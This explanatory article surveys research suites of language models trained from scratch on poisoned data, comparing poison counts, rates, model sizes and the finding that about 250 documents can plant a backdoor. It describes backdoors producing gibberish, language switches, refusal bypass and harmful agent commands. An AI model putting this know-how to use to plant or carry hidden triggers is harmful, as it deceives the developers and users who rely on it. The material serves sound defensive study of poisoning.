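# Language model suites trained from scratch to study data poisoning and backdoors

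## What data poisoning is and why researchers train models to study it

Data poisoning means planting documents in an AI model's training data to change how the trained model behaves. The concern is greatest for large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, because their developers gather much of the training text from the public web, where anyone can publish. Since 2024, several groups of safety researchers have studied the problem by training language models from scratch on data that they have mixed harmful documents into. They usually train a model suite, which is a set of models that share one recipe and differ only in chosen factors, such as size or the amount of poison. The models in these suites have between a few hundred million and 13 billion parameters.

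A language model's parameters are the adjustable numbers it uses to compute, from a stretch of text, a probability for every token that could come next. A token is a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the developer runs billions or trillions of tokens through the model, and an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the parameters to make the actual next tokens slightly more probable. The model is trained to predict any text that gets past the developer's filters, so a hoax changes the parameters in the same way as an encyclopedia entry.

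A pretrained model mostly just continues text, and post-training turns it into an assistant or an agent. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes the post-training methods now in common use. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to imitate example answers. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains it on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. More recent recipes add reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which the model attempts tasks whose results a program can check. Anything a model learns from poisoned pretraining data has to survive post-training before it can affect a user.

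Poisoning is older than language models of this kind, and the US standards agency NIST (2025) lists some real cases in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. Microsoft released the chatbot Tay on Twitter in 2016 and took it down in less than a day, after users poisoned it through their conversations. At about the same time, attackers sent millions of emails to corrupt Gmail's spam filter. Those systems kept learning after release, so an attacker could watch them and respond. Poison for pretraining, by contrast, has to be in the corpus before training starts, and the attacker learns only much later, if ever, whether it worked.

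Most of the research concerns backdoors, which are planted behaviours that appear only when the input contains a chosen trigger, such as a particular text or pattern. The standard example is deliberately harmless. The model writes normal prose unless a certain nonsense word is in the prompt, in which case it writes gibberish. Researchers call this a denial-of-service backdoor. Anthropic, the AI company that helped run the largest of these experiments, gives two reasons for choosing it. Gibberish is easy to measure, and it shows up in a model fresh from pretraining, whereas a backdoor that produces insecure code can be measured reliably only after further training in writing code. Some poison needs no trigger and changes a model's output for all users, but a backdoor is harder to notice because routine tests are unlikely to contain the trigger.

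### Poison count and poisoning rate

Researchers measure the amount of poison in a corpus in two ways. The poison count is the number of poisoned documents, and the poisoning rate is the share of all training tokens that are in those documents. The choice of measure hardly matters for a single corpus, but the same poisoned documents make up a smaller share of a larger corpus. Much of the research is about whether the count or the rate determines if an attack works.

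Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, used poisoned documents that averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contain 420,000 tokens. Their smallest model, with 600 million parameters, trained on about 12 billion tokens, and 250 poisoned documents made up 0.0035% of that data. Their largest, with 13 billion parameters, trained on about 260 billion tokens, so the same 250 documents made up only 0.00016%, less than a twentieth of the smallest model's share.

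The larger model got more data because of a result about how to spend a training budget. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models, from 70 million to more than 16 billion parameters, on between 5 and 500 billion tokens, and fitted a formula for the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text:

L(N, D) = E + A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ

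Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the unpredictability of language itself, which no model can remove. The second term is the penalty for having too few parameters, and the third is the penalty for having too little data. Training takes roughly 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, so on a fixed computing budget a larger model means less data. Increasing only one of the two leaves the penalty for the other in place. By this and two other methods of estimation, the best split increases both in about equal proportion as the budget grows, so a model twice as large needs about twice as much data. To test this, the team trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It outperformed Gopher, which had used the same computing budget on 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens.

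Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter became the usual rule of thumb, and training at that ratio is called compute-optimal or Chinchilla-optimal. Under this rule, larger models train on more data, so a fixed percentage of poison means more poisoned documents. The table applies the ratio to the four model sizes that Souly and colleagues trained, assuming their average document length.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Poisoning rate with 250 documents | Documents needed for a rate of 0.1% |
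|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | about 7,100 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | about 24,000 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | about 83,000 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | about 155,000 |

Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) used the 0.1% rate in the last column for most of their experiments in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*. They point out that it allows the attacker a billion tokens for every trillion in the corpus. For a compute-optimal model with a trillion parameters, which by Hoffmann's estimates needs about 21 trillion tokens, it would mean more than 12 million documents. The volume of clean data would therefore protect large models if an attack's success depended on the share of the corpus that was poisoned. But if success depended on the number of poisoned documents, a bigger corpus would only give the attacker more places to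 hide them. The experiments of Souly and colleagues suggest that the number matters, since about 250 documents were enough at every model size they tried.

Current practice widens the gap between the two measures further. According to *Open-weight models*, a collection of findings from the research group Epoch AI, by August 2025 recent models with downloadable weights had trained on about 20 times the Chinchilla ratio of tokens to parameters. This figure counts only active parameters, those the model uses for any one token. Epoch AI lists Meta's Llama 3-70B at 15 trillion tokens, or 214 per parameter. In that corpus, 420,000 poisoned tokens would be about three millionths of one percent. Developers accept the extra training cost partly because a smaller model is cheaper to run afterwards. A suite that stops at 20 tokens per parameter therefore leaves out much of the clean data that a commercial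 model of the same size would get.

The number of poisoned documents is also an imperfect measure, because documents vary in length. It can be compared reliably within a suite but only roughly between suites. The smallest dose Hu and colleagues tried was 2,500 documents, ten times the 250 in the earlier study. But their documents averaged only about 200 tokens each, for a total of 500,000 tokens (0.0005% of a 100-billion-token corpus), so the total amount of poisoned text was nearly the same in both studies.

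### How to tell whether a backdoor works

Researchers detect gibberish automatically by measuring perplexity, which is how improbable a text is to a language model. Perplexity is one divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model gives the tokens, so one very unlikely token can raise it considerably. If every token has a probability of one in 50, the perplexity is 50. Fluent prose has a lower perplexity than random characters. Zhang and colleagues used a separate model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, to compute the perplexity of each response and counted the response as gibberish if the result exceeded 100, which means roughly that the average token had a probability below 1%.

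With a threshold like that, researchers can compute an attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs on which the model shows the planted behaviour. Souly and colleagues instead reported their gibberish results as the average increase in perplexity when the trigger follows a test prompt, and treated an increase of more than 50 as the sign of a working backdoor. This average is not interchangeable with a success rate, because it can be high when most outputs are somewhat garbled or when only some are extremely garbled. An attack that raises perplexity by 400 is also not twice as successful, for an attacker's purposes, as one that raises it by 200.

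A backdoor's measured success rate depends on how many tries the model gets. Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can set off a backdoor on one try and fail to on the next. Hu and colleagues ran each prompt 32 times and counted a success if the behaviour appeared at least once, reasoning that a deployed system receives the trigger repeatedly. This is a reasonable way to describe the danger, but it gives much higher rates than a single try. If the tries were independent, a behaviour that appears 2% of the time would appear at least once in 32 tries about 48% of the time.

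A high success rate alone says little, because a broken model that writes gibberish after every prompt would score 100%. For that reason Souly and colleagues, in a second set of experiments where the trigger makes a model switch from English to German, added two checks on precision:

- Clean accuracy is the share of outputs without the trigger in which the model behaves normally. The broken model would score zero.
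- Near-trigger accuracy is the share of normal outputs when the input contains a similar but wrong trigger, such as the nonsense word with a letter changed. It exposes a model that has merely learned to misbehave after anything odd.

Both accuracies are defined from the attacker's point of view, so a high score is bad for everyone else. It means that the backdoor is narrow and therefore unlikely to be noticed.

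Neither check rules out that the trigger would disrupt any model's behaviour, poisoned or not, as a strange string of characters might. To test this, researchers give the same triggered prompts to a matched clean model, trained in the same way but without the poison. When Hu and colleagues did this for a backdoor that makes an agent issue a harmful command, the clean models never issued it, so the team could attribute the behaviour to the poison. Only researchers who can train the model twice can make this comparison.

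### Why fine-tuned and public models are poor substitutes

Because pretraining is expensive, much of the earlier work on poisoned language models relied on fine-tuning, in which a researcher downloads a finished model and continues its training on a small set of poisoned examples. But this changes when the model sees the poison. A web attacker's few poisoned documents are scattered through a long pretraining run, among billions of tokens of unrelated text, and the model then goes through post-training. Fine-tuning concentrates the poisoned examples in a short period of training, after the model already has its abilities. In 2024, Zhang and colleagues expected that the two "may differ significantly", though this was then more a suspicion than a finding.

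Research on forgetting offers some evidence that models retain data better if they first see it during pretraining. In *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026) pretrained small models on a general corpus mixed with varying amounts of text about music. They then trained all the models on the music texts until they stopped improving, by which point they predicted those texts about equally well. After further training on chemistry, the models that had seen the music texts during pretraining retained more of what they had learned. Extra exposure does not explain all of this. When the team kept the total amount of music text fixed but moved part of it into pretraining, the models did worse at first but still retained more after the chemistry training. Nobody has shown that backdoors follow the same pattern, but if they do, studies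 that insert backdoors by fine-tuning would underestimate how well backdoors learned in pretraining survive further training.

Older experiments suggest why late training might have a shallower effect. In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and Lubana (2023) examined the internals of models trained on artificial tasks and found that fine-tuning rarely altered the underlying abilities. It usually added a thin "wrapper", and a little more training on a related task could restore the old behaviour.

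The error could also be in the opposite direction. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues fine-tuned backdoors into finished models, and safety training failed to remove them. Zhang and colleagues planted a backdoor during pretraining that was meant to stop a model from refusing requests, and ordinary safety training did overwrite it. The studies also differ in the amount of poison, the ability of the models and much else, so timing may not be the cause. Still, a stand-in that could either overstate or understate the risk is a weak basis for deciding how worried to be.

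Studying commercial models would avoid the problem of scale, but nobody outside the companies knows what is in their training data. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), an annual scoring of AI developers, found them most opaque about training data and computing power. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 to 40 in a year, though the 2025 edition also added companies and criteria. A public model that passes every test may have trained on no poisoned data, may have trained on poisoned data that had no effect, or may have a backdoor whose trigger nobody tried. A few developers publish their whole corpus, so researchers can search it for suspicious documents, but they have no matching model trained without those documents to compare against.

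Developers could close part of this gap by planting harmless backdoors in their own large training runs, at several poisoning rates, and checking at the end which ones survived, as Zhang and colleagues suggest. To know exactly what poison a model was trained on, researchers outside the companies have to add it themselves and train the model. A compute-optimal model with ten times the parameters also needs ten times the data, so training it takes about a hundred times the computation. Hoffmann and colleagues estimate about 10²⁰ operations for a billion parameters, 10²² for ten billion and 10²⁶ for a trillion. A suite needs many times more, because it trains models at several sizes and doses and repeats runs.

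## How a poisoned model suite is built and what each design can isolate

Model suites are limited in how well they can isolate a single factor, because every run costs money and some factors are arithmetically linked, so changing one changes another. The choice of runs therefore determines which explanations a suite can rule out.

### From clean corpus to trained models

A team first picks an architecture and a clean corpus, usually from an open project whose training code is known to work. Zhang and colleagues used the code of OLMo, a fully open language model. They kept its standard sizes of 1 and 7 billion parameters and made three more by changing the number and width of the layers. They trained on 100 billion tokens from OLMo's corpus, Dolma, or about 5% of it. Hu and colleagues trained three sizes of Qwen3, an openly documented architecture, on the web corpus FineWeb.

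Hu's team kept the tokenizer and the optimisation settings the same at every model size, because optimisation settings can change how much poison an attack needs. When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned the commercial model GPT-3.5 Turbo on poisoned data, they varied the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the parameters. At the highest learning rate, 20 poisoned examples were enough for an attack success rate above 80%, but at a sixteenth of that learning rate it took 90 examples. If the larger models in a suite were trained with a lower learning rate than the smaller ones, the effect of the learning rate could be mistaken for an effect of size.

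The next step is to generate the poison. A short script is enough for a denial-of-service backdoor, because the planted text is random. A behaviour that has to appear in many different situations needs more varied documents, so Hu's team had a commercial language model write them on thousands of technical topics. They tested the trained models on prompts about a separate set of topics, so that a model could not succeed just by repeating a memorised document.

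All three teams insert the poison at random positions in the corpus, since someone who plants text on the web cannot choose when a model will train on it. Random placement also makes runs of different lengths comparable. Two models that are 40% of the way through training have each trained on about 40% of their poisoned documents, even if one has processed twenty times as much clean text. With 250 poisoned documents, though, one appears about every 48 million tokens in a 12-billion-token corpus and about every billion tokens in a 260-billion-token corpus.

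Most teams also train matched clean models. Zhang's and Hu's teams did so at every size, but Souly's team trained no model from scratch without poison. As a control, they ran the poisoned model on the same prompts without the trigger. This leaves open whether the trigger would disrupt any model. Their runs with only 100 poisoned documents come close to ruling this out, because those models were trained on many instances of the trigger and still did not acquire a working backdoor. But without clean models, the team could not measure whether the poison had affected the general abilities of the models they trained from scratch. Hu's team could make this comparison, and found that their poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on five standard benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for the clean model.

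The Alan Turing Institute's *t0-training*, a public code repository for repeating the gibberish experiment at small scale, includes the clean model that the original lacked. Its default model has 190 million parameters and trains on 3.8 billion tokens. The code compares a clean and a poisoned model with a paired t-test on their difference for each test document, which controls for some documents being harder to continue than others. But the test only accounts for variation between documents. Two clean models trained with different seeds would also differ somewhat, and adding more test documents would not show by how much.

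Measuring how much results vary with the random seed requires repeating whole training runs with new seeds. Souly's team trained every setting three times. Hu's team did the same for its main poisoned models, and the results varied widely. In one setting, three models with 1.7 billion parameters and the same dose of poison finished with attack success rates between 24.4% and 83.5%.

Hu's team had the resources for only one run at each of the two lower doses. They compared these runs with a single model at the 0.1% dose, which had a success rate of 20.0%. This was the highest of the three seeds at that dose, which averaged 10.5%. Even the lowest seed, at 3.8%, was above the 0.8% and 1.4% measured at the two smaller doses, so the amount of poison probably mattered. How steeply the effect falls as the dose shrinks is much less certain. Zhang's team appear to have trained only one model per setting,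 judging by the number of models they planned to release.

Finally, researchers run every model on prompts with and without the trigger. Souly's team used 300 prompts and repeated the measurement during training, which shows when the backdoor forms. Hu's team used about 1,000 prompts for each kind of trigger. In one control, they replaced the trigger with a harmless identifier to check that the model was reacting to the trigger and not just to extra text.

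### Separating count, rate and size

The poison count and the poisoning rate are linked by a simple identity:

poisoning rate = (poison count × tokens per document) / total training tokens

For poisoned documents of a given length, any two of the number of poisoned documents, the poisoning rate and the corpus size determine the third, so no experiment can change just one of them. The three suites differ mainly in which two their designers chose.

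| | Zhang and colleagues | Souly and colleagues | Hu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
| Parameters | 604 million; 1, 2, 4 and 7 billion | 600 million; 2, 7 and 13 billion | 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion |
| Training tokens | 100 billion at every size | 12, 40, 140 and 260 billion; also half and double at the two smallest sizes | 100 billion at every size |
| Tokens per parameter | 166, 100, 50, 25 and 14 | 20; also 10 and 40 at the two smallest sizes | 167, 59 and 25 |
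| Dose of poison | Rates from 0.1% down to 0.0001% | Counts of 100, 250 and 500 | Rates from 0.1% down to 0.0005% |
| Matched clean models | Yes | No | Yes, one per size |
| Runs per setting | Apparently 1 | 3 | 3 at the 0.1% rate, 1 at lower rates |
| What else changes as models get larger | Fewer tokens per parameter | More clean data, lower poisoning rate | Fewer tokens per parameter |

Zhang's team fixed the corpus at 100 billion tokens and set the dose as a percentage of it, so each poisoning rate corresponds to one count of poisoned tokens. At the 0.1% rate, the smallest and largest models both saw 100 million poisoned tokens. If the attack works equally well on both, the reason could be the equal rate or the equal count. Lowering the rate does not separate these explanations, because the count falls in proportion. The design is better suited to studying model size, since every model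 gets the same poison and the same amount of clean text.

Souly's team fixed the number of poisoned documents and gave larger models more data. This separates the count from the rate, because if the rate decided the outcome, 250 documents should affect the largest model much less than the smallest. But model size and clean data grow together in this design. The largest model has about 22 times the parameters of the smallest and about 22 times the clean text. An equal effect at both ends could mean that neither factor matters, or that they cancel out, with the larger model learning more from each poisoned document and the additional clean text weakening the effect.

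The team also trained the two smallest models on half and double the usual amount of data, to separate the effect of model size from that of the amount of clean data. At 600 million parameters, this gives nine combinations of poisoned-document count and corpus size, with the following poisoning rates.

| Poisoned documents | 6 billion tokens | 12 billion tokens | 24 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
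| 100 | 0.0028% | 0.0014% | 0.0007% |
| 250 | 0.0070% | 0.0035% | 0.0018% |
| 500 | 0.0140% | 0.0070% | 0.0035% |

Along each row, the count stays the same while the rate falls to a quarter. The table also contains pairs with equal rates and different counts, such as 250 documents in 12 billion tokens and 500 in 24 billion. The models in such a pair should behave alike if the rate decides the outcome, while the models in each row should behave alike if the count does. All nine settings use the same model size, so size cannot explain any difference between them. The additional runs also allow a fairly clean test of size, because the 600-million-parameter model with double data (24 billion tokens) and the 2-billion-parameter model with half data (20 billion) were trained on nearly the same amount of text.

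These comparisons cover only a fourfold range of clean data, whereas the whole suite runs from 6 to 260 billion tokens. Above 2 billion parameters, model size and data always increase together, probably because separating them would have taken too much computation. By the usual estimate of 6 × parameters × tokens, the nine runs with 13 billion parameters took nearly three quarters of the suite's computation, and adding half-length and double-length runs at that size would have almost tripled the total. The same estimate gives about 2.5 × 10²³ operations for the whole suite. Zhang's team reported about 1.75 × 10²³ for all their experiments.

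Resuming the training of an existing model also holds size constant, and it takes less compute than training from scratch. Souly's team did this with the 6.9-billion-parameter model from Pythia, a public suite that includes intermediate checkpoints (copies of a model saved partway through training). They added poison over a few hundred training steps, so they could try many doses without a full training run for each. The drawback is that all the poison is concentrated in a short stretch of training.

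### Why the same size means different things in different suites

Zhang's team trained every model in their suite on 100 billion tokens, about eight times the compute-optimal amount for the smallest model and about 70% of it for the largest. As a result, the larger models were not much more capable. The clean models' average score on eight benchmarks rose from 47% at 604 million parameters to 51% at 7 billion. The original OLMo models, which were fully trained, scored 56% at 1 billion parameters and 63% at 7 billion. Zhang's team saw no clear effect of size for most of their attacks and suggested incomplete training as a possible reason. The suite therefore provides some evidence about the effect of parameter count, but much less about the effect of capability.

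Hu's team found that their attack succeeded more often in larger models. They trained all three sizes on the same poison and the same amount of clean text, so neither can explain the increase. But tokens per parameter fell from 167 to 25 as the models grew. Larger models may be better at retaining a rare association, or any model may retain one better when it trains on less other text per parameter. The distinction matters for commercial models because developers usually train larger models on more data.

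Some additional runs by Hu's team come closer to separating these explanations. The team trained each model size on about 25 tokens per parameter and kept the number of poisoned documents the same across sizes. With 50,000 poisoned documents and a rare string as the trigger, the final success rates were 0.6%, 20.8% and 0.8%, from the smallest model to the largest. Each figure comes from a single run, and results varied so much between seeds in the main experiment that these runs cannot show which explanation is right.

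The identity also helps to compare suites that set the dose as a percentage with suites that set it as a number of documents. Zhang's gibberish attack clearly worked at rates of 0.001% (1 million poisoned tokens in their corpus) and above, but not clearly at 0.0001% (100,000 tokens). In Souly's experiments, 250 documents (420,000 tokens) were enough and 100 documents (168,000 tokens) were not. Measured in tokens, the two results are compatible, but the match is only rough because the documents differed in form and Zhang's team measured the effect after post-training.

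Even within a suite, document length can blur comparisons, because two kinds of poison can have the same rate but different numbers of documents. Hu's team compared prose documents that describe the planted behaviour with sample dialogues that demonstrate it, both at a rate of 0.1%. At about 200 tokens each, the prose documents would number about 500,000, which is also the number of combinations of topic and style the team prepared for them. The team prepared only 200,000 combinations for the dialogues. If it used each combination once, the dialogues were longer and fewer. The prose documents worked far better, by a margin that seems too large for the difference in count alone to explain.

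### Why some behaviours cannot be measured in a raw model

A backdoor is visible straight after pretraining only if the raw model can produce the planted behaviour and a clean model would not. Gibberish meets both conditions, as does a sudden switch from English to German, which Souly's team used in their Pythia experiments.

A backdoor that makes a model comply with harmful requests cannot be measured during pretraining, because the model has not yet had the safety training that teaches it to refuse. It continues a harmful request with whatever text is likely to follow, which is often harmful too, with or without the trigger, so the backdoor makes no visible difference. To measure it, researchers would have to finish every pretraining run and then put the model through instruction and safety training, and they could not watch the backdoor form along the way. Souly's team therefore chose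 other behaviours for their pretraining experiments.

Harmfulness is also harder to score than a switch between English and German. A program can easily tell the two languages apart, and the result depends little on how capable the model is. But a more capable model may get a higher harmfulness rating because it gives a more detailed and useful answer to a harmful question. In a suite that compares model sizes, greater capability could then look like a stronger backdoor.

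The backdoor that Zhang and colleagues planted to bypass refusals had no measurable effect after safety training. In the first version of their paper, from October 2024, they attributed this to the safety training. In the version published at ICLR in 2025, they instead explained that the poisoned models could not reliably give coherent answers to harmful requests even before safety training, so there was no working backdoor to remove. Testing only at the end of training cannot distinguish a backdoor that the model never learned from one that later training erased.

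Testing too early can also miss a backdoor. Hu's team planted a behaviour for an agent that receives its tasks in a particular chat format, which a model has not yet learned after pretraining alone. In the setting where the attack worked best, its success rates in three 4-billion-parameter models ranged from 1.3% to 85.0% after pretraining. After SFT taught the models the format, all three rates were above 83%.

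Small models raise a similar problem when the behaviour requires some skill. The code from the Alan Turing Institute includes a backdoor that affects which software tool a model chooses. It calculates the attack success rate only from outputs that contain a valid tool request. It also reports how many outputs qualify, because the rate means little if a model rarely produces a valid request.

Because of these constraints, large suites tend to use simple behaviours. Souly's team used the gibberish attack in all 72 models it trained from scratch, and left open whether more complex behaviours need more poison. Testing complex behaviours also requires post-training, though pretraining still takes most of the compute. Hu's largest model took 4.5 days to pretrain on 16 GPUs and less than eight hours of SFT on eight.

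### What the teams released

Zhang and colleagues planned to release 105 checkpoints, covering seven poisoning settings at five model sizes, each after pretraining, SFT and DPO. Four poisoning rates for the gibberish attack and one rate for each of the three other attacks would fit the total of seven settings. If they counted this way, the planned release did not include the matched clean models.

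Zhang and colleagues' public repository contains the training code and the scripts that create the poisoned data, but its front page offers no trained models to download. Its owner archived it in February 2026. The team designed the scripts to produce identical poisoned data on every run, so others can repeat the experiment if they can pay for the training.

Souly and colleagues withheld their code and data because these might help attackers, but withholding them offers limited protection when the attack is this simple. The Alan Turing Institute, which took part in the study, has since published its small-scale version, and Hu and colleagues link to their code in their paper. Trained models would be more useful to people working on defences, who may otherwise have to pretrain a poisoned model before they can test a backdoor detector on one.

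## The finding that about 250 documents suffice from 600 million to 13 billion parameters

In October 2025, Souly and colleagues reported that 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models of every size they trained, and that 100 were too few at every size. Earlier researchers had generally assumed that an attacker must control some percentage of the training data. *Examining backdoor data poisoning at scale*, the announcement by UK AISI, a British government institute that took part in the study, concluded that poisoning could be more feasible than people had believed. How well that conclusion holds depends on how constant the number of documents needed is, and on whether it stays the same outside the range the team tested.

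### Results of the main experiment

The team trained 72 models, with three seeds for each of 24 settings. Twelve settings combine the four model sizes with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at the compute-optimal ratio, and the other twelve repeat the two smallest sizes with half and double the data. The 300 test prompts were excerpts of clean text. Each model continued every excerpt twice, once unchanged and once with the trigger added at the end.

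No setting with 100 documents produced a reliable backdoor. With 250 or 500 documents, the models wrote gibberish after the trigger and normal text without it, and by the end of training the increase in perplexity was above 200 at every size. The team counted an increase of 50 as success, but any threshold between 50 and 200 would give the same result. The table shows approximate values from Anthropic's published charts for the compute-optimal models with 250 documents.

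| Parameters | Point in training at which the lasting increase begins | Poisoned documents seen by then | Increase in perplexity late in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 75% | about 190 | about 240 |
| 2 billion | 45% | about 110 | 410 to 520 |
| 7 and 13 billion | 55 to 60% | about 140 to 150 | 400 to 500 |

With 500 documents, the curves for the four sizes nearly coincide. The increase begins 20 to 25% of the way through training, when the models have seen 100 to 125 poisoned documents. It grows steeply until a little past the halfway point and ends between about 355 and 460. With 250 documents, the smallest model's backdoor forms later than the others and ends up about half as strong. The team described success as nearly identical across sizes, which fits the results for 500 documents better than those for 250. If the difference is real, it is evidence against the idea that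 large models are harder to poison, because the model with the weakest backdoor was trained on the least clean data.

The results for the two doses also line up when plotted against the number of poisoned documents seen instead of training time. At 7 and 13 billion parameters, models with 250 poisoned documents in their training data and models with 500 start to write gibberish after seeing nearly the same number, between 100 and 150. The runs with 250 documents take twice as long to reach any given count, so they have processed twice as much clean text by then. At 13 billion parameters, for example, a model reaches its 125th poisoned document after about 130 billion tokens if the data contains 250 and after about 65 billion if it contains 500. The team trained no half-length or double-length runs at these sizes, so this is the best available evidence that the amount of clean data made little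 difference to a large model of fixed size.

The charts also show that high perplexity after the trigger does not always indicate a learned backdoor. At the start of training, the trigger already raised the perplexity of the 600-million-parameter models to between 200 and 350, compared with 25 to 50 on the unchanged prompts. This effect faded over the first 50 to 100 poisoned documents, and the lasting increase came later. Any unfamiliar string may disrupt a barely trained model, but the team had no clean models with which to test this.

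### Why the share of poison cannot explain the result

The poisoning rate did not determine whether a model acquired a backdoor. 250 documents were enough for both the smallest compute-optimal model, where they made up 0.0035% of the training data, and the largest, where they made up 0.00016%. The largest model's rate is equivalent to 11 or 12 documents in the smallest model's corpus, but the smallest model did not acquire a backdoor even from 100.

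That comparison changes model size along with the poisoning rate. The additional runs at the two smallest sizes avoid this problem because they include pairs of settings with the same model size where the attack succeeds at the lower poisoning rate.

| Parameters | Setting that failed | Setting that worked |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 100 documents in 6 billion tokens (0.0028%) | 250 documents in 24 billion tokens (0.0018%) |
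| 2 billion | 100 documents in 20 billion tokens (0.0008%) | 250 documents in 80 billion tokens (0.0005%) |

The lasting increase also began at a similar point regardless of the amount of clean text. It began after roughly 150 to 250 poisoned documents in the 600-million-parameter models, whether they trained on 6, 12 or 24 billion tokens, and after about 100 to 200 in the 2-billion-parameter models.

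For the larger models, the evidence is less direct, because the effects of size and clean data may have offset each other. Souly and colleagues allow for this possibility, citing fine-tuning experiments by Dillon Bowen and others in which larger models were easier to poison. This makes little practical difference to developers who follow the compute-optimal ratio of data to parameters, because they increase both together. But developers who train well past that ratio add clean text without adding parameters, so if the effects do offset each other, their models might be somewhat harder to poison than the main result implies.

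### How constant the number is

The team tested only three numbers of poisoned documents, so its final results place the minimum between 100 and 250 at each model size. The minimum could rise from 110 for the smallest model to 240 for the largest without changing which runs succeeded. The learning curves make such a large rise unlikely, since the largest models began to write gibberish after no more poisoned documents than the smallest. However, a model that has seen 150 poisoned documents partway through training is in a different state from one that finishes training with 150. Developers usually lower the learning rate during training, and fine-tuning results from the same paper show that a lower learning rate raises the number of poisoned examples needed. Runs with 125, 150 and 200 documents would locate the minimum much more precisely.

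The final results do limit how fast the minimum could grow. Suppose that it follows a power law:

minimum number of documents = c × Dᵏ

Here D is the number of training tokens and c is a constant. The minimum is the same for every corpus if k is 0, and a fixed percentage of the corpus if k is 1. Between the smallest and largest compute-optimal models, D increased by a factor of 21.7, while the minimum increased by a factor of at most 2.5, from just over 100 documents to 250. So k is at most ln 2.5 / ln 21.7, or about 0.3. The minimum may still increase with D, but much more slowly than in proportion to it.

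When Souly and colleagues fitted formulas to their smaller experiments, they found hints that larger datasets require more poisoned examples. The best formula for resumed pretraining did not include the amount of clean data. In fine-tuning, however, the required number of poisoned examples grew with the logarithm of the logarithm of the dataset size, which is extremely slow. According to the formula for GPT-3.5 Turbo, enlarging the dataset from 1,000 to 100,000 examples raises the required number by only about five. Souly and colleagues caution that many other formulas could fit the same results.

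There is also a theoretical reason to expect the required number of documents to be only approximately constant. *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) mathematically analyzes a single artificial neuron that can learn to detect a trigger. In that model, when the poisoned share of the data falls to a hundredth of its original value, the trigger has to be about three times as strong for the attack to work equally well. An attack that kept the same trigger and number of poisoned documents would therefore slowly become less effective as the corpus grew.

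Perplexity is a poor guide to whether large and small models are equally vulnerable, because it stops increasing once the backdoor is well established. By the end of training, the 2-billion-parameter model's perplexity increase was between 410 and 520 with 250 poisoned documents, and no larger than about 460 with 500. Since doubling the number of poisoned documents did not strengthen the measured effect, perplexity at this level could also fail to show a real difference in vulnerability between two model sizes. The number of documents at which the increase begins is more informative, but harder to read precisely from noisy curves.

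With three runs per setting, the team could also have missed occasional failures. If 250 documents failed in a third of runs, all three runs in a setting would still succeed about 30% of the time. This is unlikely to have happened in every setting, but it could affect a comparison between two of them. Chance can matter a great deal close to a threshold. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned agents on varying numbers of poisoned examples. In one setting near the minimum, four runs that differed only in the seed ended with attack success rates between 23% and 99.7%.

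It is also unclear whether the attack depends on the number of poisoned documents or the total amount of poisoned text. The team generated all the poisoned documents in the same way, so the two increased together. A model may need to encounter the trigger on 250 separate occasions, or it may need 420,000 tokens of poisoned text in any form. Anthropic remarks that an attacker who could guarantee the inclusion of one web page could always make that page longer. If the attack depends on the amount of text, one very long page might replace many short ones, but none of the 72 runs tested this.

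### Extending the result to production corpora

Some descriptions of the finding extend it beyond what was measured. An Oxford summary of the work by Souly and colleagues states that 250 documents can produce a backdoor "regardless of model size or training data volume". Anthropic instead limits the claim to simple backdoors in its own setup and says it is unclear how far the trend will hold as models grow.

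The largest corpus in the experiment had 260 billion tokens, about 43 times as many as the smallest. Meta's Llama 3-70B trained on 15 trillion, a further 58-fold increase, approximately. The power law gives a rough idea of what could happen over an increase of that size. The table assumes that 250 documents is the minimum at 260 billion tokens, the least favourable assumption for the attacker that the results permit.

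| Growth of the minimum beyond 260 billion tokens | Documents needed in 15 trillion tokens |
|---|---|
| None (k = 0) | 250 |
| The fastest growth compatible with the experiment (k = 0.3) | about 840 |
| In proportion to the corpus (k = 1) | about 14,400 |

Even 14,400 documents is far fewer than researchers used to assume an attacker would need. A poisoning rate of 0.1% would require almost 9 million documents of the same length. For a gibberish backdoor, it therefore matters little whether the minimum is exactly constant or grows slowly. A more serious possibility is that something changes abruptly outside the tested range, which no formula fitted to smaller runs can rule out. For example, the experiment tested no model with more than about 40 tokens per parameter, whereas Llama 3-70B had 214.

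*Gaperon* (2025), the report on a suite of French-English models, provides some evidence from much larger corpora. Its developers trained models with 1.5, 8 and 24 billion parameters on 2 to 4 trillion tokens. They included 25,600 poisoned documents in which a trigger makes the text switch from English to French, and another 25,600 in which a different trigger makes it switch to German. They spread these documents through the training run, and each appeared once. After training, they tested the models on 1,000 web documents that were not in the training data.

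| Parameters | Switched to French after the French trigger | Switched to German after the German trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 91.2% | 89.6% |
| 8 billion | 98.9% | 98.3% |
| 24 billion | 99.3% | 99.0% |

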